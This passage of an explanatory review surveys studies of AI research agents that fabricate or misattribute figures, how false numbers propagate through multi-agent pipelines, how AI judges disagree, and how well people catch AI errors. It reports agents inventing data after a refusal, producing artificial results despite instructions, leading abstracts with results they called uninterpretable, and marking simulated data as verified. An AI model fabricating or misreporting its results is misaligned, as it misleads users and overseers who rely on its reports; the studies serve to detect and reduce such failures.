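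Searching the files for a number can expose an invented figure, like the charity's $310, but not a misattributed one, like its 14%. In the labelled samples, 87% to 95% of the unsupported figures passed such a search, so reviewers have to check which run produced the number.

Misattribution is also easier to prevent than invention. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents save results under descriptive names and insert them into the paper automatically instead of retyping them. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they found. An agent could still insert the wrong entry, but a reviewer could follow the link to see which entry it used. The study also includes an automatic checker that looks for the right source as well as the right value.

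### What happened when a second model judged the papers

OpenAI made both the benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, and the two agents with the most passes. To see how much the results depended on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same instructions, criteria and scoring rules. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 submissions. Of the other eight, Opus 5.5 passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one.

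In this sample, changing the judge cut the failure rate from 80% to 60%. If Opus 5.5 had overturned verdicts at the same rates across all 135 submissions, about 51 would have passed instead of 21, and the overall failure rate would have been about 62% instead of 84%. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and left out submissions with very large files.

Small disagreements can have this effect because a submission has to pass every criterion, and there were about 18 per submission. Suppose a paper has a 95% chance of passing each of 18 criteria, independently. Its chance of passing them all is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. If a slightly more lenient judge raises the chance on each criterion to 98%, the overall chance rises to about 70%. Real criteria aren't independent, but the difference between the judges was similar in size. On average, the share of criteria that Opus 5.5 marked as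 failed was 5.4 percentage points lower.

The two judges agreed more on the ranking than on the pass rates. Under both, OpenAI's agents failed the fewest criteria, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which could indicate favouritism, but the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Nobody has checked the disagreements to see which judge was right.

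Each judge's own verdicts were not fully consistent either. Lee and colleagues had both models grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%. A benchmark that reports one pass rate from one judge does not show either kind of variation.

### A meta-analysis with assumed data

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) reports a broader audit. Eight AI systems each attempted 100 tasks based on published science, and a judging agent searched the files from all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure. One of the cases is much closer to an ordinary research summary than the experiments above are.

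An agent using the model MiniMax M3 was carrying out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies into one estimate. The earlier studies had measured weight gain at different doses. When the agent tried to fetch the data from one of them, it got back an explanation that the tables were unreadable images, followed by a refusal to "fabricate or estimate these numbers".

The agent then wrote a script that did roughly that. It rebuilt the average weight gains from fragments of text and assumed starting values. The script's comments mention an assumed gain of about 2,800 grams in the control group, which didn't receive the treatment, and also a reported gain of about 3,110 grams. From these averages the script calculated effect sizes using a standard measure called Hedges' *g*:

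*g* = *J* × (treated mean − control mean) / pooled standard deviation

Here *J* is a small-sample correction factor slightly below 1. The agent reported an effect of +0.29 at a dose of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to +0.94. At 15% it reported an effect of −2.55 with a *p*-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The assumed control value can change the result from a benefit to a harm. Suppose the treated animals gained 3,000 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 200. Ignoring the small correction, a control mean of 2,800 gives an effect of +1.0, a large benefit, while a control mean of 3,110 gives −0.55, a moderate harm.

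The confidence interval doesn't show this. It reflects the uncertainty from studying a limited number of animals, and its formula assumes the averages were measured. A reader with statistical training might notice that the interval from −0.07 to +0.94 isn't centred on 0.29, but some legitimate methods also give lopsided intervals.

Tracing the −2.55 back to the script would not have exposed the problem either, because the error was in the script's inputs, as in the Boeing example. The agent fabricated the averages, so the effects calculated from them are unsupported. To discover the fabrication, an auditor has to read the script and compare its inputs with the original studies.

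Fei and colleagues note that some of the groups in the meta-analysis used values reported in the original studies, and that the agent did call the step a "reconstruction". They place the case on the border between inventing results and circular reasoning, in which a test relies on the agent's own assumptions. Even so, the conclusion about dose depended on the made-up data.

Fei and colleagues also describe invented results as rare. This failure occurred in 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 but in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max, the highest count, so "rare" fits some systems but not all. The error in these counts is unknown because, although the judging agent agreed well with human experts overall on a sample of 50 runs, the researchers don't report its accuracy for each kind of failure.

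### Why the rates differ so much

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. This much-quoted figure represents eight of ten machine-learning tasks, all carried out by Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When its code failed to run, the agent often generated artificial results, even when instructed not to. With only ten tasks, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 44% to 97%. The model is also several generations old, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

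It happens to be close to the 84% failure rate in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, but the two figures measure different things:

| Study | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Results based on artificial or placeholder data | 8 of 10 tasks |
| Lee and colleagues | At least one failed integrity criterion | 84% of papers |
| Lee and colleagues | Numbers that contradict the evidence | 63% of papers |
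| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | A number that the files don't support | Roughly 23% to 31% of numbers |
| Fei and colleagues | Claims that don't trace to code or logs | 60.5% of runs |
| Fei and colleagues | Invented results | 3% to 36% of runs, depending on the system |

The range for Alfaqeeh and colleagues is an estimate based on results from two parts of their sample, weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers.

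How an audit defines fabrication greatly affects its results. Two of these audits tested Claude Opus 4.8. Lee and colleagues' judge found numbers that contradicted the evidence in 12 of the model's 15 papers, while Fei and colleagues' judge found invented results in three of its 100 runs. Lee and colleagues' count includes misattributed figures, whereas Fei and colleagues' is meant to cover only inventions. Lee and colleagues also gave agents a detailed list of experiments and deliverables, so the agents had many more requirements they could fail to meet.

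Error rates also depend on whether a study counts numbers or papers. The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could process contained about 147 numerical claims each. If each number had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 77% of such papers would contain at least one error. A paper-level rate can therefore be high even when nearly all the numbers are right. It can also be too low. The judge in Lee and colleagues' benchmark applied only two or three criteria on number tracing to each paper, so it could have missed errors outside the main results.

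An average over several models may describe none of them well. GPT-6 Astra failed the integrity check on four of its 15 papers, and the judge found no numbers that contradicted the evidence in any of them. Six other agents failed on every paper. Results on a particular system, or at least on models of the same generation, are a better guide to how far to trust it.

### Whether a human reviewer would have noticed

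None of these audits measured how often a person reading the finished paper would have caught the errors. The agents also worked without human review between stages, so the audits provide no direct evidence about that kind of review.

Chen and colleagues asked ten machine-learning experts to review the AI-written papers, and the experts caught some invented results because the values were implausible. One expert pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, but the paper gave 0.65. The AI judge, which could inspect the code and logs, found more cases than the experts, who mainly read the text. Chen and colleagues give examples of this difference but don't report a detection rate. The errors that the experts caught were also unusually easy to see, since a real score from the wrong run would normally look plausible.

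Lee and colleagues also showed AI-written papers to the scientists who had proposed the problems and asked them whether each paper met its goal, what its main weaknesses were and how it compared with their own work. The AI judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgements about whether a paper had met its goal. This agreement supports the judge's verdicts on scientific success. But the scientists were not asked to check numbers against logs, so it provides little evidence about the integrity verdicts or about how many false numbers the scientists overlooked.

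Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers miss more failures when they don't check the files. In one of Fei and colleagues' cases, an agent claimed to have cross-checked its conclusions against a catalogue of 30 passages from one historical text and 14 from another, but its code contained no such catalogue. An AI grader that didn't compare the report with the code gave the report full marks. In a separate test on the 50 runs that experts had labelled, a model that saw only the transcript found 63.5% of the failures, while a judging agent with access to all the files found 80.7%. The judging agent also followed a more thorough procedure, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference. Human reviewers might do better or worse than either system.

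Human readers can also catch problems that a number-by-number audit would miss. Another agent in Fei and colleagues' study reported that a simple model for forecasting a building's energy use had an error 22.4% lower than a neural network's. The arithmetic was exact and the experiment was real, but the neural network had barely learned anything, so beating it meant little. The agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review section, but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. A reader who reached the review section could have caught the problem without opening any of the agent's files.

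## Experiments that follow a false figure from stage to stage

Audits provide little evidence of what each later agent in a pipeline did with a wrong number. Researchers can study this directly by changing a number at a known point, letting the remaining agents work as usual, and looking for the false number in each agent's output. Because they know the right value, nobody has to judge whether the figure is wrong. The main weakness is that later agents may treat planted errors differently from the ones agents make on their own.

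The fullest experiment of this kind is Singh and Pawar's *The Hallucination Snowball*, the source of the Boeing example. They argue that a false figure changes form as it moves through a pipeline and becomes harder to catch at each stage, so when people check matters more than which tool they use. Their results support part of this argument, but several of the headline numbers are weaker than they look.

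### Planting the errors

Singh and Pawar started with 150 questions about real company filings, with answers prepared by experts. They dropped ten that had no number to alter and expanded the other 140 into longer assignments. For each assignment, the researcher agent extracted figures from the filing, the analyst calculated changes and ratios, the writer wrote 300 to 500 words, and the reviewer checked only for consistency. All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

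Before the analyst received the researcher's notes, a program altered two or three numbers in each set, 346 in total. Of these, 270 were dollar amounts, 49 were percentages and 27 were other large numbers. The program raised or lowered dollar amounts and large numbers by 15% to 40%, and moved percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. It did not change years.

The Boeing example illustrates the change of form:

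| Agent | What happens to the false cost | What a checker now needs |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The notes give $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion | The filing |
| Analyst | It becomes an 8.3% rise on the previous year | The filing, the previous year's cost and the calculation |
| Writer | It becomes "significant cost headwinds" caused by supply chains | All of these, plus evidence about the cause |
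| Reviewer | The passage gets approval | The same, although nothing in the text looks wrong |

In the example, an 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. The true figure of $63.1 billion would be a fall of about 4%, so the writer explained a rise that never happened. The example is probably an illustration rather than one of the 346 planted errors, because its 12.8% error is below the experiment's 15% minimum.

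### Detection at each stage

Singh and Pawar looked for the planted errors in two ways. They asked GPT-4o to act as a forensic auditor and flag suspicious claims without access to any sources, which automates review by eye. They also ran a numeric matcher, an ordinary program that checks whether the numbers in a text are within 1% of values on a reference list. Those values came from the experts' answers, the supporting passages, and the researcher's notes before they were altered.

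| Output of | Model judge without sources | Numeric matcher | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both methods' rates fell most at the first handoff, where the analyst turned raw figures into changes and ratios. The judge's rate fell by 11.6 points and the matcher's by 18.8. The reviewer made little difference.

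Some of the decline may have a more harmless cause. An altered number can go undetected because it is well hidden or because a later agent left it out. In a later experiment with a different model, 39% of the planted errors were missing from the final report even though nobody had checked anything. Singh and Pawar describe 82 errors (23.7%) as surviving undetected to the end because neither method caught them in the reviewer's text, but they don't separate the errors that were still there from those that had dropped out.

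They also state that every planted error was detectable at the first stage, which doesn't fit their table. A rate of 97.7% means that both methods missed about eight of the 346 errors. Their results do show that at least one method caught each error at one or more of the four stages. A few errors that both methods missed in the researcher's notes were caught at later stages, so the pipeline occasionally made an error easier to see.

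The matcher also had an advantage that no real checker would have, because its list included a clean copy of the notes. In practice, somebody has to find the right line in the filing. If the researcher agent had misread the filing before the experiment altered anything, the list would have included the misread value as correct.

### Why dollar amounts were harder to catch

Using a better model as the judge improves detection, but only up to a point. When Singh and Pawar gave the altered notes to four other models, again without sources, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. All four caught altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts.

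Part of the reason is that a wrong dollar amount more often looks plausible, but the program also altered the two kinds of number differently. It changed no dollar amount by more than 40%, whereas adding eight points to a 6% profit margin more than doubles it, and subtracting eight points turns the profit into a loss. The percentages may have been easier to catch largely because they changed more in relative terms.

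Reviewers therefore still need to be careful with percentages. Changing the housing charity's 9% to an equally believable 12% would fall within the experiment's range.

Most of the models in the experiment were old by late 2026, and current ones would probably notice more errors. But even a model that reasons better can't determine which of two plausible costs appears in a filing it hasn't been given, unless it remembers the filing from training. Singh and Pawar are right about this limit, even if their rates are out of date. Their estimate that Qwen3.5 would catch only 60% to 65% of errors in the final text is weaker evidence, because they didn't test the model on that text and assumed its detection would decline as GPT-4o's had.

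### Checks at every handoff

For their last experiment, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it in three versions. One had no checks, one had a numeric matcher after the reviewer, and one had a matcher, which they call a gate, at each of the three handoffs. When a gate caught a wrong number, it added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected figure.

| Result | No check | End check | Check at every handoff |
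|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 26 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 96 of 140 |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The fall from about 60% to 16% is large, and chance can't explain it. But the comparison with the end check is unfair, because no agent remained to act on what the end check found. It could flag errors but not remove them, so it had no way to lower survival. If someone had corrected the errors it flagged, survival could have been much lower, since a similar matcher in the detection test still caught 67.1% of the planted errors in the reviewer's text.

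The experiment therefore compares checking and correcting with checking alone, and doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The detection table is better evidence for checking early, since both methods did best on the researcher's notes.

Since the end check couldn't change a report, the small differences between the first two columns presumably reflect chance variation between runs. Singh and Pawar put the loss in quality from the gates at 0.51 points by comparing them with the end check. Compared with no check, the loss is 0.23 points, which is less than the 0.28-point gap between no check and the end check, two versions that should have produced equally good reports. The scoring also didn't capture the gates' main benefit, because it measured internal consistency without any reference values. A fluent report with a false cost could therefore outscore an accurate one with a gap in it.

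In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate flagged a number as wrong, a later agent removed the number but didn't put in the right one. Only one of the 266 flagged numbers was actually correct, so false alarms don't explain these failures. Human checkers can guard against the same problem by writing the correct value and its source into their notes, then confirming that the value reaches the next draft.

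### Why the gates don't multiply

Singh and Pawar also offer a probability model for predicting how many errors survive a pipeline of any length. They take the share of errors that each gate misses and multiply the shares together:

P(survival) = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The prediction that 10.6% of errors would get past all three gates holds only if the gates fail independently, so that an error the first gate misses is no more likely than any other to be missed by the next. The paper's own results rule that out. Together the gates caught 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% got past all three, more than twice the predicted share. The second and third gates together caught only five of the 85 errors that the first gate missed.

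The gates probably make the same mistakes because they run the same program. For example, the matcher can fail to recognise that "$71.2B" and "71200" (in millions) are the same amount, and running it three times doesn't fix that. Similarly, three people who read a report by eye may all miss the same plausible number.

The measured survival rate of 16.2% is closer to the prediction, but partly by luck. Some errors the gates missed disappeared from the text anyway, and some they caught stayed in.

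A related problem affects the claim that errors become nearly impossible to catch once they are in prose. Singh and Pawar base this on the last gate's miss rate of 89.3%. They calculated that rate from all 346 errors, although by then most of them had already gone:

| Gate after | Errors still in the text | Errors caught, out of all 346 | Caught, as a share of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
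| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | About 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | About 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | About 43% |

The last column is an estimate because it assumes that the errors each gate caught were among those still in the text. Even so, it suggests that the final gate caught over two fifths of the remaining errors. Prose seems to make errors harder to catch, but not nearly as hard as the 89.3% implies.

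The paper's own appendix contains two misattributed figures. It lists 163 errors as surviving only with the gates and nine as surviving only without them, which would mean that the gates let many more errors through. The totals match the main results only if the two labels are swapped. Both counts seem to be real, and a search of the results for "163" would find it. The paper had already been accepted for a workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

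### Giving later agents the source

The reviewer in this pipeline had no source documents, so its failure shows little about what a reviewer with them could do. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied access to the source in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They split 120 arithmetic word problems among four agents, planted a false step and a wrong answer in the first agent's output, and changed how many of the later agents could see the original problem.

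With Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, the pipeline solved 57% of the problems correctly without the planted error. With the error, and with only the first agent able to see the problem, it solved about 21%. Showing the problem to the next agent as well raised this to about 53%, and showing it to all three later agents raised it to 60%, so most of the recovery came from the first agent that could check the error against the original problem.

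Bu and colleagues also added an inspector agent. An inspector that could see the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 percentage points more than one that couldn't, depending on the model. With two of the four models, an inspector that couldn't see the problem changed no results. Something similar happened when the reviewer approved the Boeing passage. Passing on the full transcript of earlier work was a poor substitute, because the transcript included the planted error.

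The experiment used small models without extended reasoning, and its sources were arithmetic problems, which are easy to consult because a few lines contain everything an agent needs. A company filing can run to hundreds of pages, and a research summary may draw on dozens of documents. The experiment shows that access to the source can make a large difference, but not that a reviewer with a folder of PDFs would do equally well.

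Noticing an error is also different from fixing it. In *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026), models debated or reviewed answers to difficult mathematics and science questions. When a model changed an answer, the new answer was wrong between 53% and 94% of the time. Very few of these changes spoiled a correct answer, so the models were mostly replacing one wrong answer with another. The same could happen if a reviewer flags a figure and an agent without sources produces a new one.

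More objections don't necessarily mean better review. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewing their own work detected more errors than any other arrangement tested, but they also rejected 35% of their correct answers, and accuracy didn't improve significantly.

### Errors that research agents make on their own

The planted numbers match nothing in the filing, so they resemble fabricated figures rather than typical natural errors. Most of the unsupported figures that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were real numbers in the wrong place. A numeric matcher would let many of these through at every gate, so catching them takes a checker that traces each number to its source.

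Zhan and colleagues studied natural errors in commercial research agents with a benchmark called DeepHalluBench, first released in January 2026. They reconstructed each system's visible plans, searches and summaries, broke them into single claims and actions, and sorted the failures into four groups:

- Grounding errors are claims that the cited or retrieved sources don't support. They include fabrication, where nothing the agent retrieved supports the claim, and misattribution, which here means a wrong citation.
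- Noise-induced errors occur when the agent finds relevant evidence but neglects it.
- Intent errors occur when the plan departs from the user's request or ignores part of it.
- Propagation errors are planned steps that rely on an earlier false claim.

The six systems had different weaknesses:

| System | Fabricated claims | Claims with a wrong citation | Planned steps that rely on an earlier error |
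|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | Not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.9% |

These error rates don't reflect everyday use. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 questions because two other agents had hallucinated most on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. Gemini rejected none of those 25. Salesforce's system rejected 20, but it also got none of the 25 comparable answerable questions right.

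The claims cover all subjects, not only numbers. In tests with known answers, the automatic checker correctly judged 95.2% of claims based on Wikipedia and 87.3% of scientific claims. Its error rate of nearly 13% on scientific claims is as large as many of the rates in the table, so differences of a few points between systems mean little.

The percentages in the last column and the snowball experiment measure different things, so they don't conflict. Singh and Pawar planted errors and found that 60.7% of them survived. Zhan and colleagues counted all planned steps, most of which had nothing to do with any error, and found that at most 1.8% relied on an earlier error. The runs they checked by hand averaged about 155 actions, so 1% of a run of that length would be one or two steps. A false claim repeated in the final report wouldn't count as a planned step.

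### Where natural errors enter

Singh and Pawar planted every error at the first handoff, so their experiment can't show whether real errors tend to start early. Zhan and colleagues traced chains of related errors in the three systems whose work was visible enough to trace. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. Salesforce's system made a larger share of its errors late. When the researchers replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 on 20 questions, the share of late propagation barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.7%. This small test of one system suggests that a pipeline's design can matter as much as its model.

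Wang, Wen and colleagues looked at longer runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026). They examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems that answered questions or wrote software, and had Claude read each run in full to locate the earliest error that contributed to the failure. In the 88 runs from their main source, this error came a median of 18% of the way through. It was a fabrication in 25 of the 95 runs and a bad decision made with adequate information in 40.

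The method favours early errors, because Claude was looking for the earliest one. Human annotators had marked the decisive mistake in the same 88 runs, and in 37 of them Claude chose an earlier step. Claude's choice was within one step of the annotators' in 59% of runs. No person has checked a sample of Claude's other labels, including its judgement of which errors were fabrications.

With these reservations, the natural errors support Singh and Pawar's advice to check the first handoff. Checking there also takes the least work, because a reviewer can compare short notes directly with their sources. But Salesforce's system shows why later stages need checking too, since errors can enter after the early notes are written.

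Wang and colleagues also found false answers that no agent had written. In 26 of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system with a coordinating agent, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and crashed the coordinator. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software still printed a "final answer". The researchers found these cases with a simple text search, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. A reviewer who examined only the agents' reasoning would not have found where the answer came from.

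### What later agents do with an error

Later agents in the snowball pipeline lacked the evidence to catch a false cost, but in natural failures, agents often have the evidence and don't act on it. In 68 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway, as when a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The agents at Failure-First similarly copied a wrong count from a metrics file instead of querying the database.

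A reviewer therefore needs the sources, but having them may not be enough. The reviewer must also be told explicitly to look up each number, and should record what the source says.

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and no response fully removed the error. This overstates the problem because the sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes any run in which an agent caught an error, fixed it and went on to succeed. The snowball experiment is better evidence because it followed every planted error. There too, the agents corrected fewer errors (54.0%) than the gates caught (76.9%). Both studies support the view that a check should end with a confirmed correction, not just a flag.

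Not all errors reach the final report, however. Agents in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) did multi-stage data analyses in which the right decision was sometimes to stop. Experts examined 32 cases in which an agent had gone ahead with an invalid analysis. In 17 of them, the agent drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action in its final report. In the other 15, it left out the invalid result or replaced it with something acceptable. Roughly half of these errors, which the agents made themselves, therefore reached the conclusions, compared with 60.7% of planted errors in the snowball pipeline without checks. The two rates measure different things, but in both cases many errors disappeared without outside help.

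Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, go further and report that errors decrease as more agents revise a text. They had chains of agents write about subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third. Agents corrected 35.2% of the claims tracked between stages and worsened 7.3% of them.

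The headline fall is probably overstated. The average score for each model matches the average for its position, so the main runs seem to have used GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third every time. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect Llama's lower score on this measure. In a separate test with different orders, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 to 0.338 when it came last, compared with about 0.418 when it came first. The improvement in that fairer comparison is a little over half the headline figure. GPT-5.3's factual accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions, so later revision may have made the text more cautious without making it more accurate.

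Whether a later agent can correct a mistake also depends on the subject. It can correct one about photosynthesis from memory, but not a wrong percentage from an obscure housing evaluation. The result is therefore compatible with the snowball experiment, in which agents could rarely have known the right figure without the filing. Revision by further agents should help most with well-known facts and least with the numbers people commission research to find.

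How a study counts surviving errors can also change its conclusion. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) withdrew an earlier finding that false information spread when agents shared messages. In a later version of the experiment, one travel agent had the wrong destination, and an AI judge's error score rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when the agents could read one another's output. But the judge had counted any mention of a wrong fact, including sentences that reported a conflict between agents. When Rodrigues counted only facts that an agent stated as its own, the rise disappeared. Of 50 outputs by the other agents, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another agent or source, and none adopted it.

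That reanalysis relies on AI judges and covers only ten trials with shared messages, in which agents were told to flag discrepancies. It still matters for any experiment that searches reports for a planted number, because a simple search would count the false figure as a surviving error even in a report that says "the notes gave $71.2 billion, but the filing gives $63.1 billion."

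## Experiments on people checking AI-supplied figures

The reviewers in those experiments were all language models. Researchers have also planted errors in AI output and asked people to find them, which measures how often a person notices an error. The audits could not measure this. Most participants were members of the public or students. They usually judged one answer at a time instead of a finished report, so the results apply better to someone checking an extraction agent's notes than to someone reading a whole summary.

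### Emissions figures with the table on screen

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the problem directly. The researchers showed 2,784 people in the US tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether it was correct. (Scope 3 emissions include those of a company's suppliers.) The researchers, not an AI, wrote the sentences, and they based the errors on the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task.

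Each person judged ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the scores, and four of those seven came with a wrong figure. How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| What was wrong with the figure | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

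The first row resembles a fabricated figure, and the second is a misattributed one. Misattributed figures easily pass a search of the files, but people with the table in front of them caught nearly as many of these as of the altered digits. They were checking against the source, and only had to find the right cell and read its headings. Without the table, a participant could not have told whether a company emitted 533 tonnes in 2020 or 869, its figure for the year before.

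Even so, people missed almost a quarter of the misattributed figures under very favourable conditions, with one number to check and a small table beside it. If a report contains five such errors and a reviewer has an independent 77% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all five is 27%.

The low rate in the third row is more worrying because the rules were at the bottom of every screen, including that a figure had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes. In one further table, from BlackBerry, the supposed AI figure was correct, but only 21% of people judged it correctly. They needed to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions from the average mix of the local grid or from the electricity contracts they have signed. The housing charity would face the same difficulty if an evaluation reported the fall in gas use both with and without an adjustment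 for mild weather, because a reviewer could open the right page and still approve the wrong figure.

These rates come from very few tables. At most seven of the ten contained a wrong figure, and Beck and colleagues divided those among four types of error, counting the wrong year and the wrong scope separately. The 31% may therefore reflect one confusing table as much as a whole type of error.

Overall accuracy was between 66% and 68%, only 9 to 11 percentage points above the 57% that someone would have scored by rejecting every figure without looking.

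### What did and didn't change the results

Beck and colleagues paid participants £1.95 for the task and offered half of them a further £0.75 if their accuracy was in the top 10%, but the offer didn't improve accuracy. The researchers suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or too hard to win. A professional who could lose a client over a false figure has a much stronger incentive, so the result doesn't readily apply to professionals. But no bonus seems likely to help someone who doesn't know the two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions.

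The AI's early record made no meaningful difference either. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, yet both groups did about equally well on the next seven. This is some evidence against the idea that a few correct answers make reviewers less careful. But three is very few compared with the hundreds of correct answers a reviewer at work might see before the first error.

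Beck and colleagues call attitude to AI the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. A tendency to reject figures improves accuracy when more than half of them are wrong, but in a summary with one wrong figure in fifty it would mostly produce false alarms. Choosing sceptical reviewers may therefore help less than the experiment suggests. The researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so some other trait could explain part of the difference in accuracy.

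Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The paper's abstract emphasizes that this requirement made people less engaged and more likely to accept errors. People who had to supply a value did miss more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but a statistical model that adjusted for personal characteristics showed no difference.

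Which of these matters more depends on how much harm each mistake does. Missed errors and false alarms count equally toward accuracy, but a false alarm in a research summary may waste a few minutes, while a missed error gets published. The abstract's concern is therefore reasonable even though accuracy didn't fall. Beck and colleagues recommend that where this is a problem, one group should flag wrong figures and another should correct them, so that nobody can save work by approving a number. But this adds a handoff, where corrections can get lost, as some did in Singh and Pawar's pipeline.

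Errors were also much more common in this experiment than in most real use. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 23% to 31% of the numbers were unsupported in papers that agents wrote on unusually hard research problems. The share could be far lower in an ordinary summary, and people who rarely meet an error may look less carefully for one. The catch rates probably show how well attentive people do when they have good reason to be suspicious.

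### The full text, a few passages or an explanation

Most sources don't fit on one screen, so software often offers reviewers a shortcut. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested two common shortcuts with 162 people from the US general public. Participants checked 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. In one case, the true answer was that feeding predators had cut nest predation from 53% to 22%, while the false version was that it had raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70%.

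One group could open the full article. Two others could not, but one saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the other saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
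| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The first three rows are the researchers' averages, and the last two follow from them. If *c* is the share of wrong answers that people caught, and 30% of all answers were wrong, then:

correct judgements − answers accepted = 0.3 × (2*c* − 1)

For the explanation group, the left side is −5.7 percentage points, so *c* is about 40%. The estimates are approximate because 30% was an average, but Irons and colleagues also found that the explanation group caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups.

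This barely shows in the overall scores. The small differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and all three groups were about equally confident. People who read explanations accepted nearly everything, which was the right decision for the 70% of answers that were true. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and everyone had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have scored about 95% and the full-article group about 90%. An organisation that judged its reviewers by overall accuracy would then prefer to give them explanations, even though people who read explanations missed six in ten errors.

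Irons and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that passages save people the work of finding the evidence but leave the decision to them, while explanations also recommend a decision. In their account, people given a recommendation engage less with the evidence and become less able to notice a mistake. Participants given explanations trusted them no more than other groups trusted the passages or the article. But they had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group.

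The design probably made explanations look worse than they need to be. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer, right or wrong. The model sometimes produced objections anyway, and the researchers kept them. An explanation that gave the case for and against might mislead people less. Still, many research tools ask a model to explain its own output, and a reviewer can easily mistake the result for an independent check.

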